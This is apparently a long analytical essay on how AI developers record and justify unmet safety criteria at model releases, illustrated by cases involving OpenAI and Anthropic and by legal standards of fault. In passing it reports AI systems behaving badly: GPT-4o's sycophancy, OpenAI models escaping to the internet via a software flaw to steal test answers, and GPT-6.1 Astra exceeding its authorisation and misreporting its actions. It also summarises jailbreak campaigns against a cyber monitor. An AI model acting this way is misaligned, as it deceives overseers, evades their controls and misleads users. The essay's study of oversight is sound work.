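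Anthropic still commits to stronger safeguards in some circumstances, depending on what its competitors do. The main circumstances involve "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work as needed to achieve this. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it must at least match their overall protection, or delay until it can. If a competitor has clearly implemented a safeguard better, at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

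Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong requirements that it might lower, and now begins with weaker ones that it might raise. Someone has to lower a requirement on a particular day, but a requirement can stay unchanged without anyone doing anything. If the file for a 2027 release contained nothing about competitors' safeguards, a reader could not tell from it whether Anthropic had looked for strong evidence and found too little, or had never looked.

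Anthropic must document more if it openly relies on marginal risk. This applies when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its own models add little to that risk. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

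If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the report alone, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. This follows the principle behind MIL-STD-882E that more senior people should accept larger risks. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is limited, which should prevent the approvers from claiming later that they thought the risk was small.

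The rule depends heavily on the words "high" and "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about interpreting the policy, so would presumably decide whether marginal risk was central to the argument or only supported it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition of "low" or "medium" risk. Anthropic rated its risks as low in both its 2026 reports, so it has not yet had to rely on this rule.

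### Changing the criterion

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The previous version had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning especially capable employees under a government's control. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the standard.

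Anthropic's policy page describes this as a minor revision to a footnote, and the policy's changelog gives the reasons. The weapons scenario behind the standard involved many people using an unguarded model. The company thought this more likely to result from a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

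Anthropic recorded the change with a date, a version number, a reason and a marked-up comparison with the old text, which is better evidence than a quiet edit would leave. But the changelog does not mention the coming release or record whether Anthropic's security met the old standard. If it did, the edit made little practical difference to the release; otherwise, the edit turned an unmet criterion into a met one just over a week before the launch. The timing alone does not show which happened, since a company about to apply a standard for the first time has an innocent reason to read it closely and correct it. Anthropic could have settled the question by adding a sentence that compared its security with the old wording.

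Anthropic had been more forthcoming when it introduced version 2 in October 2024. It listed several ways it had fallen short of version 1 during the policy's first year. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Version 2 lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

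That list shows which criteria the company missed and how it changed them afterwards, but it is harder to tell which shortfalls were deliberate. Anthropic had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report, so somebody knew about them by then. It also explained that the three extra days had let staff improve the tests. A manager may have allowed the delay for that reason, or the company may have noticed the benefit only afterwards.

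A change can also make a framework stricter in one respect and looser in another. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help attackers cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz thought replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to a weapon. A model might cross one version of the threshold and not the other, so a statement that a model was "below the threshold" means little without the version number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which makes the comparison easier.

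Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define, and the company acknowledges in its changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic treats the threshold as met if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In April 2026 it clarified that this meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

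This last change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. The non-profit evaluator METR, which had access to unpublished data, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by the cut-off date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that they had not. Zinner reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the private report. When a result is this close to the threshold, a small change in the definition can decide whether a criterion applies.

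On 10 November, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both findings can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. He found no separate announcement, and identified the change by comparing versions of the prospectus.

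The prospectus shows that Anthropic made a deliberate finding by a particular date, but the public cannot see enough of the company's forecasts to judge its reasons. Meeting the threshold does not require the company to stop. The policy calls for measures such as central logs of all critical AI development, which staff would analyse with AI for signs of security threats or misconduct. These logs could help an investigator work out who knew about a problem, if they also cover the discussions that led to a release.

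Anthropic keeps a clearer history for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the text of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. This practice is close to Michael Nygard's rule that a team should keep its superseded decisions. One goal, to match the combined participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks, dates from 19 February 2026 and had a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic marked it as completed on 6 October and took it off the Roadmap on 19 October. Under the policy, the company will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it, and readers can use the archive to check whether it has done so.

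### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Until recently, an American developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than its reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how they define capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review both when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

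SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety, so a company's legal duties depend on what it has promised. If Haverkamp's company had put its 95% filter requirement in its published framework, a release at 91% would probably violate the law whether she had accepted the shortfall or never noticed it. Her signed decision would help only if the framework allowed exceptions; otherwise it would mainly prove that the company had known about the shortfall.

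The company could lawfully lower the requirement first. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If Haverkamp's company cut the figure to 90% on 9 March and released the model on 12 March, the public might not see the change until 8 April. The EU's Code sets a much shorter deadline, but only for sending the new version to the AI Office. Anthropic's rule is stricter than California's on this point. Its board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect.

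SB 53 also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it has implemented its framework, but it protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that announced "all criteria met" because a reviewer had misread two test dates might have a defence. That defence would be much harder to argue if the company's head of safety had already replied to an e-mail about the 91% result. The e-mail would matter even though SB 53 does not require Haverkamp to write a decision record.

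New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

Companies can partly choose which of their promises become enforceable. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy leaves legal requirements that go beyond or differ from the policy to separate documents. Departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not automatically violate SB 53, and an investigator has to establish which document contained the criterion.

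### Firm criteria or flexible ones

Laws that require companies to keep their promises give them a reason to promise less, and most frameworks were already imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. The assessment covered what companies had written, not how they behaved, and its results predate the third version of Anthropic's framework.

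Anthropic gives several reasons for making its criteria more flexible. It argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do, so if a company paused alone, developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests and safeguards future models will need, and that its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid. The policy therefore mostly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, without prescribing the evidence.

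Williams and Freund give a further reason, which concerns the quality of the record. Under version 2, declaring that a model had reached a high capability threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Strict consequences can therefore encourage the oversights that a criterion is supposed to prevent, because staff have good reason not to look too closely.

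Their own first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, particularly to the loss of the commitment to pause, but they came to see it more favourably. They thought that Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or relied on the footnote. Relying on the footnote would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an honest statement of what it would do, with regular Risk Reports. But they worried that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report, this would cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause, and that the company would still be judging its own progress.

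Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and believes that dropping version 2 broke promises on which people had based important decisions. He objects that criteria are only statements of intent if a company can reinterpret or rewrite them when they become inconvenient. By August he had stopped taking such documents literally. He expected a leading developer to change or find a way to ignore a threshold that a seemingly harmless model had technically crossed, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically had not.

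He thinks companies should be able to relax a rule sometimes, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a decision is pending, and he thinks companies should sometimes make real sacrifices to keep to a threshold they now think is mistaken. People in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule should not count, and he sees advance commitments as protection against that.

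The incentive that Williams and Freund describe is a good argument against attaching an automatic pause to every threshold, but a much weaker one against precise criteria. Anyone can see that 91% is less than 95%, but a reader may have to work through a report as long as the August one, which Mowshowitz puts at 186 pages, to find the flaw in a "strong argument". If nobody finds the flaw, the release will appear to have met its criterion.

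A company could keep precise criteria and still let executives decide what to do when a model fails to meet one. Before each release, it would publish the results beside the criteria, along with any changes to the criteria's wording since the previous release. Competition is a poor excuse for refusing, because a company can publish a missed result without delaying the launch. It would give up some privacy and perhaps some goodwill, and SB 53 would require it to state openly in its framework that executives can make exceptions.

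## What the records of actual AI releases show

Outsiders seldom see anything like Haverkamp's one-page decision. They usually have a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model, and sometimes a later explanation or reply to critics. These documents can rule out some of the six histories behind an unmet criterion, but they rarely leave only one. The sample is also skewed, because outsiders mostly learn of a gap when a company discloses it or a watchdog spots it.

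### Doubts before the GPT-4o launch

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the subject, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

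A fuller account followed on 2 May in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, had staff experts spend time using it, and tried it with a small group of users. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

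The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

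In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "didn't catch this before launch" and that it had considered holding the update back. The two statements are compatible because they concern different risks. The company missed the sycophancy, which nobody had identified and no launch criterion covered. It knowingly took the chance that its testers had noticed something important that the metrics didn't capture. This is a weak form of risk acceptance because the testers' description, "slightly off", gave little indication of what might go wrong.

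The post is good evidence that somebody made a decision, because a company looking for an excuse would do better to claim that nobody had noticed anything. But the post dates from after the rollback, so it cannot show whether anyone wrote the decision down beforehand. It shows that the testers' doubts reached whoever decided, but it identifies the decision-makers only as "we" and does not show how strongly the testers had put their case.

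OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch. It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It had previously used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Explicit approvals would also give later readers a place to look for each decision.

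### Anthropic's first compliance review

The shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 concerned its regular testing, not one particular release. Anthropic found them in its first review of whether it was following its own policy. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions one problem besides the late tests and the missing techniques. Staff used a different set of evaluations from the "placeholder" ones in the original policy, and the company had not been clear about how and where they should note such changes.

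Somebody must have chosen the replacement tests, so the substitution was not an oversight. Anthropic judged that the new tests gave a more accurate picture than the placeholders, and it may well be right. The weakness was in the record, because if staff do not know where to note a change, a later reader who finds a test that differs from the policy cannot easily tell whether someone approved it.

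The missing techniques included chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in steps before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. Their absence is harder to classify because the announcement fits two explanations. A reviewer may have taken the resulting scores at face value and recorded a mistaken pass, or the testers may have known about the limitation and decided that it didn't matter because the models were still well short of the thresholds.

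A manager's message agreeing to the three-day delay, sent before the deadline, would be enough to show deliberate acceptance. Anthropic did not say when anyone agreed to the delay.

Anthropic judged in the review that the risk had been minimal, but this does not show that anyone made the same judgement when each gap arose. The company also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, which suggests that at least some of the gaps had gone unnoticed. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Jared Kaplan was taking over from Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy. McCandlish had held the role for the previous year, so an investigator who wanted to know about the delay would have to ask him.

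### GPT-5.3-Codex and the jailbreaks that did not block it

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

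OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes weaknesses in one of the safeguards that this rating required, an AI monitor that reads prompts and answers and can block dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the answers that it should have caught.

OpenAI also asked testers to defeat the monitor. Some spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that would work on all six harmful sample prompts. They found six universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones, which worked on at least four of the prompts. In a separate 2,151-hour campaign, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed a single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries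 per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber tasks.

OpenAI wrote that the jailbreaks its own testers had found "are not blocking and will be remediated". It reasoned that new jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that its other monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that were publicly reported. It also listed other remaining risks, including that an attacker might split a campaign into many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, found that the measures sufficiently reduced the risk.

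This comes closer to a published risk acceptance than anything in the GPT-4o or Anthropic cases. The card identifies the weakness, measures it, explains why the company went ahead, and has the same date as the release. OpenAI also acknowledged that the testers had worked with earlier Codex models and that the results might differ for the new one, though probably not by much. The card does not name the executive who accepted the committee's finding or give a deadline for the repairs, but a fuller internal report sent to the committee may contain both.

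It is less clear that the jailbreaks left any criterion unmet. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the card sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thought that six complete jailbreaks implied that there were many more, and that OpenAI was essentially relying on inconvenience to deter attackers. He may be right, but he is criticizing OpenAI's decision, and nobody could reasonably argue that OpenAI had overlooked the jailbreaks.

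### A requirement reinterpreted on release day

The same system card contains a much more disputed passage about misalignment. A misaligned model works against what its developers intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists the harm each capability level might cause in one column and the safeguards that level requires in another. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

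The harm column is narrower. It describes how models able to get round OpenAI's safeguards could undermine its control of every other risk, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The dispute is about whether that condition also limits the requirement in the safeguards column.

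OpenAI wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities, and had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex possessed long-range autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The company had been monitoring internal use of its models for about five months, but only after the fact, and wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the requirement did apply, OpenAI comes close to conceding in the card that it had not met it.

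The Midas Project alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied. The company said the model had shown no long-range autonomy on the substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework's wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

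OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for the harm described beside it. But the requirement contains no condition, and people generally expect a rule to include any exceptions.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it could not rule that out either. This objection holds even if one accepts OpenAI's reading. The card also describes the model's performance on simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". That does not show the model had reached the level the framework describes, but it makes the lack of a proper test more serious.

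The note in the card shows that by release day someone had compared the requirement with the model and seen a possible conflict, which rules out the simplest kind of oversight. The gap probably reached senior staff too, because the Safety Advisory Group took part in judging autonomy. The remaining explanations are that the requirement never applied, in which case no criterion was unmet, or that OpenAI changed the criterion by reinterpreting it when the model was nearly ready.

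The word "recently" is too vague to settle whether OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning. An e-mail from 2025, written before any model was near the High level for cybersecurity, could show that it had. If staff first proposed that meaning after seeing the model's cyber results, the note would look much more like a late edit to the policy. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone with legal powers had asked for such an e-mail.

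### The "Critical" threshold

The argument about autonomy returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that a model capable of this clearly had long-range autonomy. If he is right, OpenAI's own reading from February would require the misalignment safeguards.

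This argument is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it doesn't depend on the disputed wording, but it still doesn't establish that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI could have introduced them after February and then seen them fail, which is different from never installing them.

Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

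Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough, but that doubt applies only to the first route. The second would depend on whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson said that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The lack of an answer is poor evidence that nobody had compared the incident with the definition. But without one, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had concluded that the threshold did not apply, had not yet decided, or had decided to continue anyway.

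Public authorities were in a better position to find out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still announced an investigation, according to the news site Mission Local. The site also reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

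OpenAI has since released two models that it does rate Critical for cyber capability, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The rating is not evidence of an unmet criterion, because the 2025 framework allows development to continue once the company has specified safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. To classify these releases, a reader would need to know when OpenAI concluded that each model was Critical and when it specified the safeguards. The promised halt was never needed if the safeguards came first, but if work on a model continued after that conclusion and before the safeguards were specified, someone either accepted the departure from the promise or forgot about it.

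### Claude Mythos Preview and the meaning of "public"

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. It announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and that a limited set of partners would use it for defensive cybersecurity instead.

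A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, alleges that the company missed one deadline and perhaps two. Whenever Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed that report's analysis. It also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

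By then, some of the companies in the programme had been using the model for several weeks. They included operators of much of the world's computing infrastructure, such as Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had extended access to more than 40 other organisations as well. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule on significantly more capable releases as a reason for the discussion, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. If so, it is hard to see why the earlier release to its launch partners was not one too. According to the post, this was a violation on most plausible readings.

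One commenter, who did not work for Anthropic, defended the company. He thought "public deployment" naturally meant that members of the public could use the model, and they could not. He suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a draft written when the company still planned a general release. Others replied that, on this reading, the policy would cover internal use and general availability but not releases to selected outsiders. The thread contains no reply identified as Anthropic's.

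If the commenter's explanation is right, every criterion was met and the only mistake was a careless paragraph. If the writer's is right, Anthropic either overlooked the early access when it applied its rule or knew about the rule and chose to wait. None of the passages quoted in the thread defines a public deployment or gives the date when Anthropic decided that this was one.

The 30-day rule is even harder to assess, because the period starts when Anthropic determines that the internal model is covered. Anthropic published in time if it made that determination after about 8 March, and the period never began if it didn't make one. Anthropic judged the risk of harmful autonomous behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the writer could not tell whether this counted as a "significant" additional risk. The writer consulted Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that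 had first identified the problem with the launch partners, and it rated the case for a breach as strong.

Version 3.1 of the policy, published on 2 April, compared a model's risks with those of models in a prior Risk Report, not public models. The writer noted that this version came too late to excuse a missed deadline in March. The new comparison could still matter if Anthropic had not decided by 2 April whether the model was covered.

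Claude Opus also quoted a passage from Anthropic's risk discussion in which the company reportedly admitted that it "was not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic cannot have accepted that level of risk on 24 February. Continued use became acceptance only when someone learned of the higher risk and kept using the model anyway. The post does not show when that happened.

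The writer called much of this nitpicking and doubted that the details mattered much for catastrophic risk. But deciding whether a deployment is public is easier than most judgements about advanced AI, and the writer thought a company that can be relied on for easy judgements is more likely to make harder ones correctly.

### A shortfall that stopped a release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model fits none of the six histories because the company noticed the shortfall and did not accept the risk. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The model would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help.

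Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other concerned how it reported its actions. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had been on the market for less than a month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

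In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI let good user trials outweigh its testers' doubts. It later promised that problems such as deception could block a launch, and seventeen months after that, such a problem blocked one. The public evidence doesn't show that the promise caused this decision, but it does show that OpenAI could refuse to launch a model because of a bad result about its behaviour. So when the company releases a model with a known weakness, it evidently could have chosen not to.

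The reports of Jain's explanation do not make clear whether the new model was required to do at least as well as the previous one, or whether that comparison only illustrated how far it fell below a fixed standard. Under the first standard, a company could release a model that behaves badly as long as the previous one behaved just as badly. The question would matter more if GPT-6.1 Astra had been released, because someone would then have to prove that the risk of launching it was accepted. Using the model inside the company would be a separate decision and would need its own record.

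### The missing date

The table classifies each gap by the history that the public evidence best supports.

| Release and gap | What the evidence supports | What would settle it or complete the record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Nobody identified it, and no launch criterion covered it | The testers' original comments |
| GPT-4o: testers' unease | Deliberate acceptance; whether anyone recorded it beforehand cannot be told | A note from before the launch, naming who decided |
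| Anthropic, 2024: tests three days late | Cannot be told | The date on which someone agreed to the delay or noticed it |
| Anthropic, 2024: placeholder tests replaced | Deliberate change, unclearly recorded | The reason for each change and who approved it |
| Anthropic, 2024: weak elicitation | Cannot be told; perhaps a mistaken pass | The date on which staff first knew of the weakness |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: jailbreaks | Recorded acceptance, though perhaps of no unmet criterion | The approver's name and a deadline for repairs |
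| GPT-5.3-Codex: misalignment safeguards | Cannot be told; either the rule did not apply or OpenAI changed it | The date on which OpenAI adopted the narrower reading |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model: Critical threshold | Cannot be told | A dated comparison of the incident with the definition |
| Claude Mythos Preview: early access for partners | Cannot be told | A dated decision on whether this was a public deployment |
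| Claude Mythos Preview: 30-day rule | Cannot be told | The date on which Anthropic decided whether the rule covered the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: failed behaviour tests | Noticed and not accepted | The scores and the standard |

Most of these companies published a reason for what they did, and OpenAI published detailed results for GPT-5.3-Codex. The approver's name is missing from almost all the records, but adding it would not resolve most of the open cases. If OpenAI named the executive who released GPT-5.3-Codex, readers still would not know whether the narrower reading of the framework came before the model's test results. All six cases marked simply "cannot be told" lack a date on which somebody knew of the gap or reached a conclusion about the criterion. Haverkamp's record gives this date in its "Known since" line.

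Her record also assumes that the 95% requirement applied to her release. In four of the six unresolved cases, people dispute whether a requirement applied. A developer could settle this by listing, on the day it rates a model, every requirement that the rating might trigger. Beside each, a named person would write "applies" or "does not apply", with a reason and the date. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the entry would have read "Misalignment safeguards do not apply, because we have seen no long-range autonomy". The Midas Project could then have argued about the reason without having to guess when OpenAI had thought of it.

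## How responsibility is assigned when acceptance was never written

A court or regulator may have to decide who was at fault for a release even if nobody recorded a decision about the unmet criterion. Judges can seldom establish what a manager was thinking at the time, so many legal rules don't depend on it. Some hold people responsible for what they should have known. Others shift the burden of proof to whoever holds the records, or make one named person accountable for a whole area of work.

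### Four degrees of fault

Definitions differ between countries, but lawyers commonly distinguish intent, recklessness, wilful blindness and negligence. People act with intent if they mean to cause a result or know that it is practically certain. They are reckless if they know of a serious, unjustified risk and take it anyway. They are wilfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it, which many courts treat as equivalent to knowledge. They are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same position, even if they never think of the danger.

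A court also has to ask what the person intended or risked. Ines Haverkamp, who signed Decision 41, intended to release a model whose filter blocked 91% of attack prompts instead of 95%, but not for anyone to build a weapon. If the law required the 95%, her signature would be evidence of an intentional breach. In a case about a death, it would show only that she took a known risk, and she would be reckless only if that risk was unjustified.

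Under German criminal law, by contrast, someone who recognises that harm is possible and comes to terms with it has acted intentionally, while someone who seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A German court would therefore look closely at Haverkamp's reasons. The word "tolerable" suggests that she had come to terms with some harm, but her condition that staff review flagged accounts within four hours suggests that she trusted the company to prevent it.

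Negligence is usually the easiest fault to prove without a decision record, because the court compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US courts often look to industry customs and standards, but that a common practice can still be unreasonable. In a 1932 case, the court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The same reasoning could apply to criterion C, the monitoring evaluation that nobody ran. If it would have taken three days and could have exposed a serious weakness, the company could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors skip such tests too.

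Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework already carry legal force in the US, because courts can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. A company that ignored NIST's advice to document its residual risks might therefore have to explain why, even though no law required it to follow that advice.

The table matches these kinds of fault to the six histories. It covers only the fault of the person who approved the release, because the company may be at fault even when she is not.

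| What happened | Likely fault of the approver | Evidence that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepted the gap in writing | Intentional departure from the criterion; recklessness about harm if the risk was unjustified | Good reasons for going ahead, which may mean no fault at all |
| Someone accepted it without writing it down | The same, but harder to prove | Signs that she never read the result |
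| Staff knew and the decision-maker did not | None, or negligence in not asking | An instruction to keep bad results from her, which suggests wilful blindness |
| Nobody noticed | Negligence, if a reasonable check would have found the gap | Proof that she had set up such a check and had good reason to trust it |
| Someone wrongly believed the criterion was met | Negligence, if the mistake was careless | Signs that she doubted the pass and avoided looking further |
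| Someone changed the criterion | None if the change was open and well founded; intent if it disguised a failure | The date on which she first saw the model's results |

Wilful blindness is easy to mistake for innocent ignorance. Suppose Paul Tran tells Haverkamp that the filter test went badly, and she asks him to leave the figure out of her summary until after the launch. She doesn't know the result was 91%, and the summary in the file seems to prove it. Only Tran's account or a message between them could show that she chose not to know.

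An organisation can also avoid bad news without anyone ordering it to. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance procedures. An investigator may then find no individual clearly at fault, although the organisation plainly was.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

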